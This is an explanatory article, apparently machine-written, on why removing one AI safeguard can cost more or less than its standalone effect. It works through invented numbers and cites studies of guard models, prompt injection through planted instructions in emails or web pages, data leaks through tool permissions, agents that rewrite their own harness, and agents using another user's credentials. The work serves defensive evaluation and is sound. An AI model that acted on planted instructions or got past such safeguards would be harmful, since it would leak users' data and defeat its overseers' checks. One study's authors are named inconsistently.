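# When removing one AI safeguard costs more than it adds alone: synergy between safety mechanisms and how to measure it

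## What do adding one safeguard and removing one safeguard measure?

AI systems usually have several protections against misuse, or safeguards. A chatbot may have an input filter that screens incoming requests, a second model (a guard model) that checks each draft answer, a permission check that restricts access to files and accounts, and written safety rules in its instructions. A system's stack is its full set of safeguards.

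Testers evaluate a stack by running a set of attacks against the system and measuring the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that end in a harmful outcome, such as a dangerous answer or an unauthorised payment. A low rate for the whole stack doesn't show which safeguards are responsible. Developers have reason to find out, because safeguards cost money, slow the system down and turn away some legitimate requests.

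Researchers can add one safeguard to a system that has none and measure how far the attack success rate falls. They can also remove one safeguard from the complete stack and measure how far the rate rises. Machine-learning researchers call the removal experiment an ablation, their general word for removing or disabling part of a system to see what changes. The two measurements are sure to match only if a safeguard's effect does not depend on what else is in place. Otherwise, removing a safeguard that achieves little alone can raise the rate a lot, while removing one that works well alone may cause no noticeable rise.

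### Origins in field trials and game theory

The statistical methods for this problem come from agriculture. In the 1920s, the Rothamsted research station in England was running field trials of crop treatments, and the accepted advice was to vary one thing at a time. Fisher (1926), in *The arrangement of field experiments*, his first attempt to set out rational principles for such trials, called this advice wholly mistaken. He argued that a question about one treatment often has no useful answer until the experimenter has also asked about another. His colleague Yates (1937) surveyed the designs that grew out of this view in *The design and analysis of factorial experiments*. A factorial experiment includes all combinations of the treatments, so the experimenter learns how the crop responds to each treatment and how changing one alters the response to the others. Statisticians call this dependence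 between treatments an interaction, and Bailey (2017), in *Inference from Randomized (Factorial) Experiments*, credits Fisher with developing the notion for factorial experiments.

The statistician George Box described an industrial case in which testing one change at a time would have missed most of the gain. Engineers at the bearing manufacturer SKF varied a bearing's heat treatment and its osculation (roughly, how closely the ring fits the balls). On a relative scale, the standard bearing had a life of 18. Changing the heat treatment alone gave 21, changing the osculation alone gave 23, and changing both gave 106. If the engineers had only tried each change alone, they would have seen gains of 3 and 5 and might well have dropped both. Undoing either change in the improved bearing would have reduced its life by more than 80 points.

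Cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together, supplies the notation. It assigns a number v(S) to every group S of players, called a coalition, and sets v to zero for the empty coalition. In an example from *A Measure of Synergy in Coalitions* (Rahwan, Michalak and Wooldridge, 2014), the players are pupils, and a coalition's value is the grade they get for a joint assignment. *Cores of Convex Games* (Oyama, 2023) defines a game as superadditive if v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T) for any two coalitions S and T that share no member, which means that two separate groups are worth at least as much combined as apart. The same arithmetic can be applied to safeguards, because it does not require players to have interests of their own.

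### Two safeguards

Let N stand for the full stack and S for any set of safeguards from it. The protection v(S) is the attack success rate with no safeguards minus the attack success rate with only S in place, in percentage points. With no safeguards there is no fall, so v(∅) = 0. For a safeguard i:

- the standalone effect is v({i});
- the removal loss is v(N) − v(N without i).

The standalone effect and the removal loss are both what Rahwan and colleagues call a marginal contribution, which is how much a coalition's value changes when one member joins. The standalone effect is a safeguard's marginal contribution to a system with no safeguards, and the removal loss is its contribution to a system that already has all the others.

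Suppose a stack has two safeguards, A and B, and testers have measured all four possible systems. (The numbers are invented, and free of sampling error.)

| Safeguards in place | Attack success rate | Protection v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0 points |
| A only | 50% | 10 points |
| B only | 45% | 15 points |
| A and B | 10% | 50 points |

The standalone effects are 10 points for A and 15 for B. Removing A from the full stack raises the attack success rate from 10% to 45%, a removal loss of 35 points. Removing B raises it from 10% to 50%, a loss of 40.

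Removing A leaves B working alone, and vice versa, so both kinds of test use the same two middle rows of the table. The standalone test compares each row with the unprotected 60%, while the ablation compares it with the fully protected 10%. Neither test is more accurate, but a team choosing its only safeguard needs the standalone effects, and a team considering removing one from a working stack needs the removal losses.

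The interaction of A and B is their joint protection minus the sum of their standalone effects:

I = v({A,B}) − v({A}) − v({B}) = 50 − 10 − 15 = 25 points.

A positive interaction makes the pair superadditive, or synergistic. Now subtract A's standalone effect from its removal loss:

[v({A,B}) − v({B})] − v({A}) = I.

Swapping A and B leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the same holds for B. The figures give 35 − 10 = 25 for A and 40 − 15 = 25 for B. With two safeguards, the difference between removal loss and standalone effect is therefore the same for both and equals the interaction, I. If I is negative, each safeguard's removal loss is smaller than its standalone effect by |I|.

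Ablation reports can easily misassign credit for this kind of gain. Removing A loses 35 points, which is 25 more than A adds alone. Those 25 points come from having A and B together, and no measurement in the table divides them between the two. Any argument for crediting them to A would apply equally to B.

Both removal losses include the interaction, I, so they add up to 35 + 40 = 75 points, although the whole stack provides only 50 and there were only 60 points of attack success to prevent. In general, the two removal losses sum to v({A,B}) + I, and the two standalone effects sum to v({A,B}) − I, which is 50 − 25 = 25 here. Rahwan and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which two players are worth 10 and 20 alone and 1,000,000 together. Their removal losses are 999,980 and 999,990, which add up to nearly twice the joint value. The percentages of "total protection lost" for each safeguard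 can therefore add up to more than 100%, so they should not go into a pie chart.

The two tests give the same result for a safeguard that adds as much protection to any combination of other safeguards as it provides alone. Rahwan and colleagues call this a dummy player, though it can be very valuable. If every safeguard in a stack is a dummy player, the stack is additive. Each safeguard's standalone effect then equals the loss from removing it, these effects sum to the total protection, and testing one safeguard at a time introduces no error.

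A published figure can differ from the 25 points here because of two conventions. The first is a factor of one half that Yates put into his definition of an interaction, in reply to the statistician Jerzy Neyman's remark that factorial experiments estimate interactions with low precision. *The rule of three*, a piece about the Rothamsted statisticians from the software company VSNi, describes this exchange. With that factor, the interaction of A and B is 12.5 points, and its standard error also halves, so the evidence for it is equally strong. The second convention is the use of percentage points. On another scale, the interaction can have a different size and sometimes a different sign.

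Rahwan and colleagues also object to using the surplus itself as a measure of synergy, because it attributes to the group any difference between how a member does alone and in company. In their counterexample, an intelligent but socially anxious pupil does badly in every group, regardless of who else is in it, so it would be odd to blame each group for the poor result. They propose measuring synergy as a deviation from the members' average contributions across groups, based on Shapley values (marginal contributions averaged over every order in which the members could join). For two players, their measure is exactly half the surplus, so A and B would again score 12.5 points, although the reason for halving is unrelated to Yates's.

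The objection matters little with only two safeguards, because B is A's only possible partner and no test could separate the effect of having any partner from the effect of having B. It does matter in a larger stack. If a permission check contributes 10 points alone and 20 points beside any other safeguard, an engineer should look for the cause in the permission check before looking for a special relationship with each partner.

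### Three or more safeguards

Part of the two-safeguard result survives in larger stacks. Take the definition of superadditivity and let one coalition be the single safeguard i and the other be the rest of the stack. Then

v(N) ≥ v({i}) + v(N without i),

and moving the last term to the left gives a removal loss at least as large as the standalone effect. This holds for every safeguard in a superadditive stack of any size. A single safeguard whose removal loss is smaller than its standalone effect is thus enough to show that the stack is not superadditive.

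The converse fails once there are three safeguards. The table below gives the protection of three invented stacks, each with an attack success rate of 60% with no safeguards in place. The three safeguards within each stack are interchangeable, so protection depends only on how many are in place.

| Safeguards in place | Overlapping pairs | Peak at two | Rising throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
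| Any one | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Any two | 10 | 30 | 25 |
| All three | 25 | 42 | 45 |
| Removal loss of each | 15 | 12 | 20 |

In the stack with overlapping pairs, each of the three safeguards has a standalone effect of 10 points and a removal loss of 15. In a two-safeguard stack, a removal loss larger than the standalone effect would prove synergy. Here, however, any two safeguards together give 10 points, although their standalone effects sum to 20. The complete stack gives 25 points, which is also less than the sum of all three standalone effects, 30.

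Suppose a system has three safeguards. Crude attacks that any one safeguard can stop account for 10 points of attack success. Another 15 points come from attacks that can take any of three routes, each closed by a different safeguard, so stopping them requires all three. Adding one safeguard alone lowers attack success by 10 points, while removing one from the full stack raises it by 15, because the other two still stop the crude attacks. Yet the full stack lowers attack success by only 25 points, less than the 30-point sum of the three standalone effects. A removal loss larger than the standalone effect therefore shows that the safeguards interact somewhere, but with more than two safeguards it doesn't show that the stack as a whole is superadditive.

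Superadditivity is also weaker than a property that people often have in mind when they speak of safeguards that reinforce each other, namely that each safeguard contributes more the more others are already there. Game theorists call a game with this property convex, or supermodular. Lloyd Shapley's *Cores of convex games* (1971) describes it as a game in which the incentives for joining a coalition increase as the coalition grows. Formally, v is supermodular if

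v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≤ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)

whenever T contains all of S and i is in neither. Every supermodular stack is superadditive, because safeguards that join an existing set add at least as much as they would if they had started from nothing. For two safeguards the properties coincide. For three they come apart.

The stack whose marginal contributions peak at the second safeguard is superadditive. Two safeguards together give 30 points, more than the 20 they give separately, and all three give 42, more than the 40 from a pair and a single safeguard measured separately. But each safeguard contributes 10 points alone, 20 beside one other and 12 beside both others. Because its marginal contribution rises and then falls, the stack is not supermodular. In the stack whose marginal contributions rise throughout, the same three figures are 10, 15 and 20.

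In a supermodular stack, a safeguard contributes least when it is added alone and most when it joins all the others, so its standalone effect and removal loss bound its contribution to any other combination. Without supermodularity, its contribution can fall outside that range. In the stack that peaks at two, the standalone effect is 10 points and the removal loss is 12, which looks almost like independence, but the safeguard adds 20 points beside a single partner. With three safeguards, that figure can still be recovered if every safeguard is tested both ways, because the unprotected system, the single safeguards, the single removals and the full stack make up all eight combinations. With four, the same tests cover only ten of the sixteen combinations and leave out all six pairs.

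### The sign trap

The calculations so far add safeguards to an unprotected system, but many ablation studies remove them from an intact one, which can reverse the sign of the result. Let L(R) be the protection lost when a set R of safeguards is removed from the full stack. In the example, L({A}) = 35, L({B}) = 40 and L({A,B}) = 50, since removing both raises the attack success rate from 10% back to 60%. The joint loss is 25 points smaller than the sum of the two single losses, which is 75. A researcher who knew only these three figures might conclude that the effects of A and B are subadditive and that the safeguards overlap.

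When the gains from two safeguards are superadditive, the losses from removing them are subadditive. Removing both loses less than the sum of the losses from removing each alone, because the first removal already eliminates the joint contribution. Removing A loses 35 points, its own 10 and the 25 from the interaction. Removing B as well loses only B's standalone 15 points, for a total of 50. In symbols, L({A,B}) − L({A}) − L({B}) = −I.

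Redundant safeguards, those that cover the same harm, show the opposite pattern. If A alone, B alone and both together each gave 50 points of protection, removing either one would lose nothing, and removing both would lose 50 points. The losses would then be strongly superadditive, even though the gains would be strongly subadditive, the opposite of synergy. "Superadditive" is therefore ambiguous in a report on ablations unless the author specifies whether it describes gains or losses.

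With more than two safeguards, the flip remains exact for a pair only if the interaction is measured with the rest of the stack in place. In the stack that peaks at two, with safeguards A, B and C, the interaction of A and B is +10 points when C is absent and −8 when C is present. Removing one safeguard from the full stack loses 12 points, and removing two loses 32, which is 8 more than the sum of the two single losses (24). A and B therefore have superadditive gains when a tester adds them to an empty system and superadditive losses when a tester removes them from the full stack. Both findings are correct, because C is absent in the first test and present in the second.

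A recent study from outside AI safety shows how the choice between adding and removing components affects the interpretation of results. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examines Geneformer, a neural network trained on gene-activity profiles of about 100 million single cells. The study uses a second network to extract features, which are patterns in Geneformer's internal activity that often correspond to a biological process. It ablates one feature by setting its activity to zero, then records how features further downstream change. It reports these changes as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The study therefore measures changes inside the network, not how well the network performs a task.

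Kendiukhov took eight triplets of features, most of them from a shared biological pathway, and ablated each feature alone, each pair and all three together, with 200 cells for every condition. He then divided the size of the joint effect by the summed sizes of the single effects:

R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|).

He counts an effect as superadditive, or synergistic, only if R exceeds 1. R averaged 0.59 for triplets from a shared pathway, and an earlier study of his found a median of 0.74 for pairs. Of 5,000 downstream effects, 94.1% were subadditive and seven were superadditive. After two features had been ablated, ablating the third usually added very little. He concludes that the network is massively redundant and contains no logical gates that need several features of a pathway at once.

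The conclusion about gates does not follow from the measurements, even if the measurements are sound. If a downstream feature is active only when A and B are both present, ablating A, B or both has the same effect, so the joint effect divided by the sum of the single effects is 1/2. If the downstream feature needs three inputs, the ratio is 1/3, and ablating the third input after the other two adds nothing. Perfect conjunction therefore produces each of the patterns that Kendiukhov takes as signs of redundancy: ratios below 1, lower ratios for triplets than for pairs, and a negligible contribution from the last feature. Backup copies, where either feature is enough on its own, would produce small single effects, a large joint effect and a ratio above 1, which he almost never observed.

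This does not prove that Geneformer contains many such gates. The features in each triplet came from an early, a middle and a later layer, so an early feature may act partly through a later one, and ablating both would then interrupt the same path twice. Cohen's d may also compress large effects. "Redundancy" is a defensible label for overlapping damage, as long as readers don't take it to mean that one feature can substitute for another. Safeguards A and B have a joint loss of 50 points and single losses that sum to 75, which gives a ratio of 0.67. They would count as redundant by the same rule, yet the attack success rate is at least 45% with either one removed.

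## Why can a safeguard matter more inside the full stack than on its own?

Safeguards can produce a positive interaction in several ways. Attackers may have several routes to the same harm, so closing one does not prevent the harm while another stays open. One safeguard may supply the information that another acts on. Each safeguard may multiply the effort an attack requires. Engineers may have tuned the safeguards to work together, or one safeguard may repair damage that another does. A team that finds a large removal loss needs to know which of these caused it, because an open route, a missing label and a badly set threshold need different fixes.

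### Several routes to the same harm

Suppose an AI assistant can read confidential records and can send data out by email, by web request and through shared folders. The developer puts one safeguard on each route. An attacker who can try all three needs only one of them to be open. In the simplest model, the attack success rate is 60% while any route is open and 0% once none is, so

v(S) = 0 if S leaves any route open, and v(N) = 60 points.

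Each safeguard has a standalone effect of zero and a removal loss of 60 points, the whole protection of the stack.

An open route doesn't always work for the attacker. If each open route succeeds with probability 1/2, independently of the others, the attack success rate with k open routes is 1 − (1/2)^k. That is 87.5% with three open routes, 75% with two, 50% with one and 0% with none. If each safeguard closes one route, then in any order of installation the first lowers the rate by 12.5 percentage points, the second by 25 and the last by 50.

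Both models assume an attacker who can switch routes. If each attack in a test set sticks to one route, and the attacks are split equally among the three routes, closing a route stops a third of them regardless of what else is in place. The effects of the same safeguards are then additive. The interaction comes partly from the attacker's ability to switch routes, which a benchmark of fixed attacks can leave out.

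*Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (Karunanithi, 2026) shows that controls on agents, AI systems that act by calling software tools, can block most individual attacks and still be likely to leave a path open for data to leak. Some of these controls rely on a manifest, which declares what each tool may read and where its output may go. One wrong entry for a confidential source opens such a path, however many other entries are right. If M independent entries are each wrong with probability p, the chance of at least one open path is 1 − (1 − p)^M, which grows with M, while the share of individual attacks blocked stays at 1 − p.

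With p at 8%, his simulated controls blocked about 92% of attacks at every size of tool catalogue. Yet 22% of catalogues with 10 tools had an open path, and 99% of those with 200 tools did. Karunanithi acknowledges that this curve follows from the formula and is not a new finding. The simulation did show that enforcement further along a chain of tools failed to catch a wrong permission. Two separate enforcement programs made the same decision on all 488,400 test paths, and neither gave any extra protection.

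He also had fifteen language models write manifests and tested them on 114 real tools. The manifests blocked 89% of attacks, but nine of the fifteen catalogues had an open path. If errors had been independent, even more catalogues would have had one. A language model that is too permissive about one source tends to be too permissive about others, and he estimates that a catalogue with 60 confidential sources behaves like one with about five independent decisions. When such a catalogue fails, it has about 14 open sources on average, compared with about five if errors were independent. Correcting a single entry would then achieve very little, just as closing a single route does in the model. His test doesn't model whether an attacker would find an open path, so an open path may not lead to a real leak.

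### One safeguard supplies another

A permission rule that keeps confidential data inside a company needs a way to identify that data. Suppose one safeguard attaches ownership labels to documents and another blocks the sending of anything with a confidential label. If the rule lets unlabelled documents through, neither safeguard stops anything on its own, so each has a standalone effect of zero. If together they give, say, 40 points of protection, each has a removal loss of 40. A monitor that searches activity logs for signs of theft similarly depends on whatever writes the logs.

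These numbers have the same pattern as those from a stack that guards two routes, but the cause is different. With two routes, removing one safeguard leaves another working on the other route. Here, the rule still runs but has nothing to act on. An engineer can't tell the two cases apart from the four attack success rates alone, but can do so by giving the rule correct labels from another source and checking whether the protection returns.

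*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a control system for agents, depends on this kind of supply. Each piece of data carries a budget of permitted destinations. When a tool combines several pieces, the result keeps only the permissions they all share, so data can lose permissions as it passes through a chain of tools but never gain any. Jiang and colleagues limit their safety claims to systems with trustworthy manifests, because the manifests set the initial budgets.

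According to Karunanithi, the same ChainCaps rule blocked 100% of attacks with manifests written by experts and 27.3% with naive ones. Assuming manifests block nothing without a rule to enforce them, replacing naive manifests with expert ones adds 72.7 percentage points of blocking with the rule and none without it, so the interaction is the full 72.7 points. This measures the effect of better manifests, not the effect of having manifests at all. The expert manifests also let all legitimate workflows finish, while the naive ones let only half finish.

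Teams that measure only protection can miss this cause. If a rule blocks whatever lacks a label, removing the labels makes the system less useful but may not weaken its protection. Designers also don't always foresee a dependency. In *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), removing an enforcement module called the governor also let through an attack that the designers had expected another module to stop.

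### Costs that multiply

Some safeguards make an attack more expensive without ruling it out. If one multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs by m, and another multiplies the price of each attempt by k, an attack that used to cost c now costs cmk. The joint increase exceeds the sum of the two separate increases by

c(m − 1)(k − 1),

which is positive whenever each safeguard raises the cost at all.

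If every attack on a chatbot succeeds at the first attempt and an attempt costs $1, a filter that blocks nine in ten attempts at random raises the expected cost of a successful attack to $10. An identity check that raises the price of an attempt to $5 raises the expected cost to $5. With both safeguards, the expected cost is $50. The filter alone adds $9 and the identity check alone adds $4, but together they add $49.

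Higher costs protect a system only if they exceed what attackers can spend. An attacker with $20 can make 20 attempts against the filter alone and succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or 87.8%. Against the identity check alone, the attacker can afford four attempts and needs only one. Against both, four attempts succeed with probability 1 − 0.9^4, or 34.4%. The filter alone therefore reduces the attacker's chance of success by 12.2 points, and the identity check alone by 0. Together they reduce it by 65.6 points, leaving an interaction of 53.4 points. An attacker with $1,000 can afford 200 attempts even against both, so there is practically no protection and no interaction to measure.

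Singh, Roy and Pushkala (2025), in *Security Without Detection*, build a defence on this principle for small networked devices, such as sensors, that run no AI model. It combines computational puzzles that a client must solve, decoys mixed in with real resources, delays after failed requests, and padding that makes responses larger. They estimate that the combination costs an attacker about $147, 2.1 times the total of about $70 when the four mechanisms are costed separately.

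Both dollar figures are calculated from assumed prices, including $50 an hour for the attacker's time, rather than measured. The formula used has decoys and padding multiply the total cost of puzzles and delays, so the theorem that the whole costs more than its parts follows from the assumption that some parts multiply others. The figures also don't follow from the formula. At the stated settings, the attacker makes 13,000 attempts with a delay of 8 seconds each, which takes about 29 hours and costs about $1,444, not the $144 that Singh and colleagues give. Nor can the formula produce a ratio of 2.1 at these settings, because decoys multiply the cost by 1.3 and padding by 1.5, which limits the ratio to 1.95.

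Singh and colleagues measured how much the mechanisms slowed attacks on a testbed of 20 devices. Puzzles alone made a password-guessing attack take 8 times as long, decoys 1.3 times, delays 4 times and padding 1.5 times. All four together made it take 32 times as long. They compare 32 with the sum of the four factors, about 15, but each factor includes the attack's original duration, so the sum counts it four times. The added time totals 10.8 times the original duration for the four mechanisms used separately and 31 times for all four together. The superadditivity is therefore stronger than they report, though the combined factor of 32 is still well below the product of the four separate factors, about 62.

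This is good evidence that the burdens compound, but weaker evidence about protection. They break down slowdown and cost by mechanism, but compare attack success only between no defence (100%) and all four mechanisms (62%). They also didn't test pairs or remove single mechanisms from the full set, so we can't tell which ones reinforce each other. Against an attacker who adapted to the defence, the combined slowdown was 4.2, about the same as delays alone achieved against one who didn't adapt.

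### Thresholds set for the full stack

Engineers can also create an interaction through the settings they choose. Suppose an input filter and a guard model each give a request a suspicion score from 0 to 10, and the system blocks the request if the scores add up to 12 or more. With both running, the attack success rate falls from 60% to 10%. If either detector goes offline and its score counts as zero, the total can't exceed 10, so the system blocks nothing. Each detector therefore has a standalone effect of zero and a removal loss of 50 percentage points.

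Now suppose the engineers lower the cut-off to 6 whenever only one detector is running, and either detector alone then gives 30 points of protection. The removal loss drops to 20 points, the standalone effect rises to 30, and the interaction changes from +50 to 50 − 30 − 30 = −10. The detectors largely recognise the same attacks, and they seemed to depend on each other only because the cut-off was fixed.

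Which figure to use depends on the decision. If a detector crashes at night and nobody adjusts the cut-off until morning, the system loses 50 points of protection. If the company retires the detector and retunes the remaining safeguards, it should expect to lose 20 points. An ablation that leaves all other settings unchanged measures the loss from a crash, which is easy to mistake for the loss from retiring the detector.

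A threshold can also become wrong because the traffic changes. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) describes a stage in a layered defence as a position in the system, not an independent module, because earlier layers determine what reaches it. If engineers tuned a guard model on the few requests that got past a strict filter, they have little reason to expect the same threshold to suit everything the filter used to stop. Researchers can check for this cause by retuning the remaining safeguards to the same rate of wrongly blocked legitimate requests and repeating the ablation, since any interaction that remains has another cause.

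### One safeguard repairs another

A safeguard can do harm as well as good, and a second safeguard may prevent the harm. For example, a monitor might store full conversation transcripts to catch slow data theft. It lowers attack success by 20 points, but the transcripts give attackers something new to steal, which raises attack success by 25. Its standalone benefit is therefore −5 points, and a team that tested it alone would reject it. An access control on the transcripts has no effect without the monitor. With both in place, attack success falls by the full 20 points because the transcripts are protected, so the interaction is 20 − (−5) − 0 = 25 points.

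*AgentSys* (2026) reports a measured case, though the benefit is in usefulness. Its agent passes each tool's raw output to an isolated worker, to keep instructions that an attacker has planted in an email or web page away from the main agent. Two more safeguards apply to the workers. A validator, which is a language model, approves or denies any action with side effects. After a denial, a sanitizer deletes text that looks like an instruction, and the worker starts again. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions. Isolation is in place in every row.

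| Added to isolation | Tasks completed with no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56.10% | 2.19% |
| Sanitizer only | 50.85% | 0.18% |
| Validator only | 57.66% | 1.54% |
| Both | 64.36% | 0.78% |

The sanitizer lowers task completion by 5.25 points without the validator but raises it by 6.70 points with the validator, so the interaction is 11.95 points. Without the validator, the sanitizer processes every tool output and deletes information that the tasks need. With the validator, it runs only when triggered, so it deletes less of that information. The sanitizer also helps the validator, because without it a denial ends the worker's subtask even when the validator was wrong.

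*AgentSys* attributes the system's balance of security and usefulness to synergy among its components. The table supports this for usefulness but suggests the opposite for protection. The sanitizer alone lowers attack success by 2.01 points and the validator alone by 0.65, but together they lower it by only 1.41. The differences are small in both columns, since isolation had already brought attack success down from 30.66%, and one task is worth about one point because AgentDojo has only 97 user tasks. The sanitizer also cleans everything in one of the two rows where it appears and only suspicious outputs in the other, so part of the 11.95 points comes from when it runs rather than what it does.

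### Why synergistic hazards make safeguards redundant

Hazards can be synergistic too, and this has the opposite effect on the safeguards against them. Let h(X) be the attack success rate when a set X of ingredients is present, and let each safeguard remove one ingredient completely. With two ingredients, the protection from removing the first is h({1,2}) − h({2}), and the same reasoning gives the other values of v. Substituting them into the formula for the interaction gives

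v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) = −[h({1,2}) − h({1}) − h({2}) + h(∅)].

The interaction between safeguards equals the interaction between the ingredients of harm they remove, with the sign reversed. The same reversal turns superadditive gains from adding safeguards into subadditive losses from removing them. If harm needs every ingredient at once, a safeguard that removes any one of them prevents it, and a second safeguard adds nothing. If any one ingredient is enough, as when several routes to harm are open, the safeguards prevent harm only when all of them are in place.

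The reversal can occur even with imperfect safeguards. Suppose attacks succeed 60% of the time with no safeguards, and each of two safeguards independently works on 90% of attacks.

| | Harm needs both ingredients | Either route is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone effect of each safeguard | 54 points | 0 points |
| Protection from both | 59.4 points | 48.6 points |
| Removal loss of each safeguard | 5.4 points | 48.6 points |
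| Interaction | −48.6 points | +48.6 points |

The sign of the interaction depends on the structure of the hazard. The safeguards are equally reliable in both columns, so a developer who knew only their reliability couldn't predict even the sign.

One well-known hazard arises when an agent reads untrusted content, can access private data, and has a tool that can send data out. Instructions planted in the content can then direct the agent to send the data to an attacker. *Unsafe Only in Combination* introduces CCL-Bench, a protocol that measures such combinations by turning existing security benchmarks into matched variants of the same task that differ in the agent's capabilities. Comparing the variants gives an estimate of how much of the risk appears only when all three conditions are present. This is a factorial design applied to hazards instead of safeguards, and superadditive risk in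 it implies that safeguards against single conditions will overlap. The paper also proposes a shield that watches for dangerous combinations and reports that attack success fell from 27.03% to 1.18% with it in place, though this measures the shield's effectiveness rather than how strongly the conditions interact.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two is a design rule with the same structure. Until research allows systems to reliably detect and refuse planted instructions, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. Developers can give up whichever property their product needs least. If a harm requires all three properties, giving up a second one would add protection only if the first restriction could fail.

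Many hazards mix the two structures. Suppose that a theft requires private data and a way to send it out, and that either email or web requests can serve as the way out. Blocking only one of these routes achieves nothing, but blocking both prevents the theft, so the two route blocks are complementary. Blocking access to the private data prevents the theft by itself. If a system has all three safeguards, removing any one of them loses nothing, because either the data block or the pair of route blocks is still intact. The interaction between the route blocks shows only when the data block is absent.

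### Cutting the links between safeguards

If safeguards depend on what they pass to each other, researchers can leave both in place and break the connection. In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) did this with a protection system for small language models, run on the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The system screens each request, chooses a policy for handling it, retrieves supporting documents where needed, and checks the answer before release.

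In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept the input check and recorded its verdicts, but no longer let a rejection stop the request. The share of harmful requests that the system intercepted fell from 81.5% to 54.0%, while refusals of harmless requests hardly changed. Across 400 requests, half of them harmful, the enforcing version was right and the other wrong in 62 cases, and the reverse was true in 8, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They conclude that coordination contributes something beyond the mechanism itself. But a check whose rejections have no effect protects no better than a missing one, so the experiment shows only that enforcement matters. It leaves open whether the input check does more when combined with other safeguards.

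Their other experiment is more informative. The final check normally compares an answer with the documents the system retrieved to write it. The researchers withheld the documents from the check but not from the model writing the answer. The share of correct release decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5% on 200 examples. Retrieval, the model and the check were all still running, so only the broken link could have caused the drop. This is the clearest example of supply. However, the damage was almost entirely to usefulness. The system blocked 34.0% of answers, up from 5.5%, and the answers it did release were about as faithful to the documents as before (95.5%, compared with 95.8%).

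Zhou and colleagues also removed whole stages, testing the input and output checks in all four combinations. On 400 harmful prompts, the attack success rate was 16.5% with neither check, 6.75% with the output check only, 0.25% with the input check only and 0.25% with both. The output check alone therefore lowers the rate by 9.75 percentage points, the input check alone by 16.25 and the two together by 16.25, which gives an interaction of −9.75. The duality predicts this overlap, because either check is enough to stop a harmful answer. A stack can therefore have a strong dependency along one link and redundancy between two of its stages. The output check's removal loss of zero was measured on direct harmful requests, which the input check already handles well.

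### Updates that are safe alone and unsafe together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for synergistic hazards in agents that update their own harness from experience. The harness is the software around an agent's language model, including its memory, prompts, reusable skills and tools. In one example from the study, one update adds Bob to a group of people who may use the company's bank accounts, and another adds an account to the agent's memory. Each update is harmless alone, but together they let Bob use an account that nobody meant to give him.

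For each pair of updates, the researchers ran the same ordinary request, with no attacker involved, under four conditions: with neither update, with each alone and with both. They kept a pair only if the first three runs were safe and the agent could still do its task with each update alone. They counted a failure if the run with both updates was unsafe and the record of the agent's actions confirmed that the combination caused the violation. They found 43 failures: 22 among 157 eligible pairs on AgentDojo, 2 among 11 on Agent-SafetyBench and 19 among 1,243 on Agent Security Bench.

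Testing updates individually and in pairs can miss failures that occur only when three are combined. For groups of three updates, Zhang and colleagues tested all eight combinations and kept only the groups in which every smaller combination was safe. They found 18 failures that needed all three updates, 15 among the 138 eligible groups on AgentDojo and 3 among the 578 on Agent Security Bench.

The request, the model and the rest of the harness stay the same across the versions, so the design supports a causal claim about the combination of updates. It does not show how common such combinations are, and the researchers say this was not their aim. They discarded every pair in which one update was unsafe alone, which also excluded any case in which a second update would have repaired the first. All the AgentDojo pairs share one tool update and use variants of one refund request, so the 22 failures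 there are closer to a few problems seen repeatedly than to 22 separate problems.

The components in this study are updates, not safeguards, so the failures are evidence of synergy between hazards. Removing any one update from an unsafe group of three makes the agent safe again, because every smaller combination had passed. But when there are many such groups, each is a different route to harm, and a safeguard that breaks up one leaves the others in place. Zhang and colleagues built a monitor that keeps a list of risky combinations and checks the agent's next action only once all the parts of one are active. On AgentDojo, it cut the failures from 22 to 2 while checking about a third of the agent's proposed actions.

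## When does removal make an important safeguard look useless?

Removing a safeguard costs little when another one stops the same attacks. Suppose attacks on an unprotected system succeed 60% of the time, and an attack must get past both A and B. A misses a share q_A of attacks and B a share q_B, independently of each other. Then

- the standalone effect of A is 60(1 − q_A) points;
- the removal loss of A is 60q_B(1 − q_A) points.

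The loss from removing safeguard A equals A's standalone effect multiplied by safeguard B's miss rate. If B misses 1% of attacks, removing A causes a loss one hundredth the size of A's standalone effect. If B misses none, removing A causes no loss, however effective A is alone. A low removal loss can therefore mean that A is weak, that B misses few attacks, or both.

If neither safeguard misses anything, removing A while keeping B changes nothing, and the same is true of removing B while keeping A. Both measurements are correct, but a team that relies on them to retire both safeguards loses all 60 points of protection, because neither test covered a system with neither safeguard. Testing each safeguard on its own avoids this error, but the results are 60 points for A and 60 for B in a stack that provides 60 in total. Their Shapley values would be 30 points each.

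### Four written rules with almost no removal loss

*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) measured this kind of overlap among written rules in an agent's harness, mainly with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, the agent writes code to do tasks for a user and has notes with login details. In "trap tasks", the note for the app it needs holds another user's working credentials. An automatic audit counts a run as harmful if the agent uses the other user's access or changes that user's account. There is no attacker, so the harm rate on trap tasks replaces the attack success rate.

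The harness that So and colleagues tested contained four safeguards. An owner label puts the owner's name on every note. A credential match tells the agent to use a credential from a note only if it matches the user's own. A login check has the agent confirm after logging in that it is in the right account. An own-account rule forbids the agent from acting for anyone but the user. They measured the harm rate for all 16 subsets of these safeguards. It was 69.2% with none and zero with all four.

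| Safeguard | Harm rate with only this one | Standalone effect | Harm rate with only this one missing | Removal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner label | 0% | 69.2 points | 0.8% | 0.8 points |
| Credential match | 0.8% | 68.4 points | 0% | 0 points |
| Own-account rule | 16.7% | 52.5 points | 0% | 0 points |
| Login check | 41.7% | 27.5 points | 0% | 0 points |

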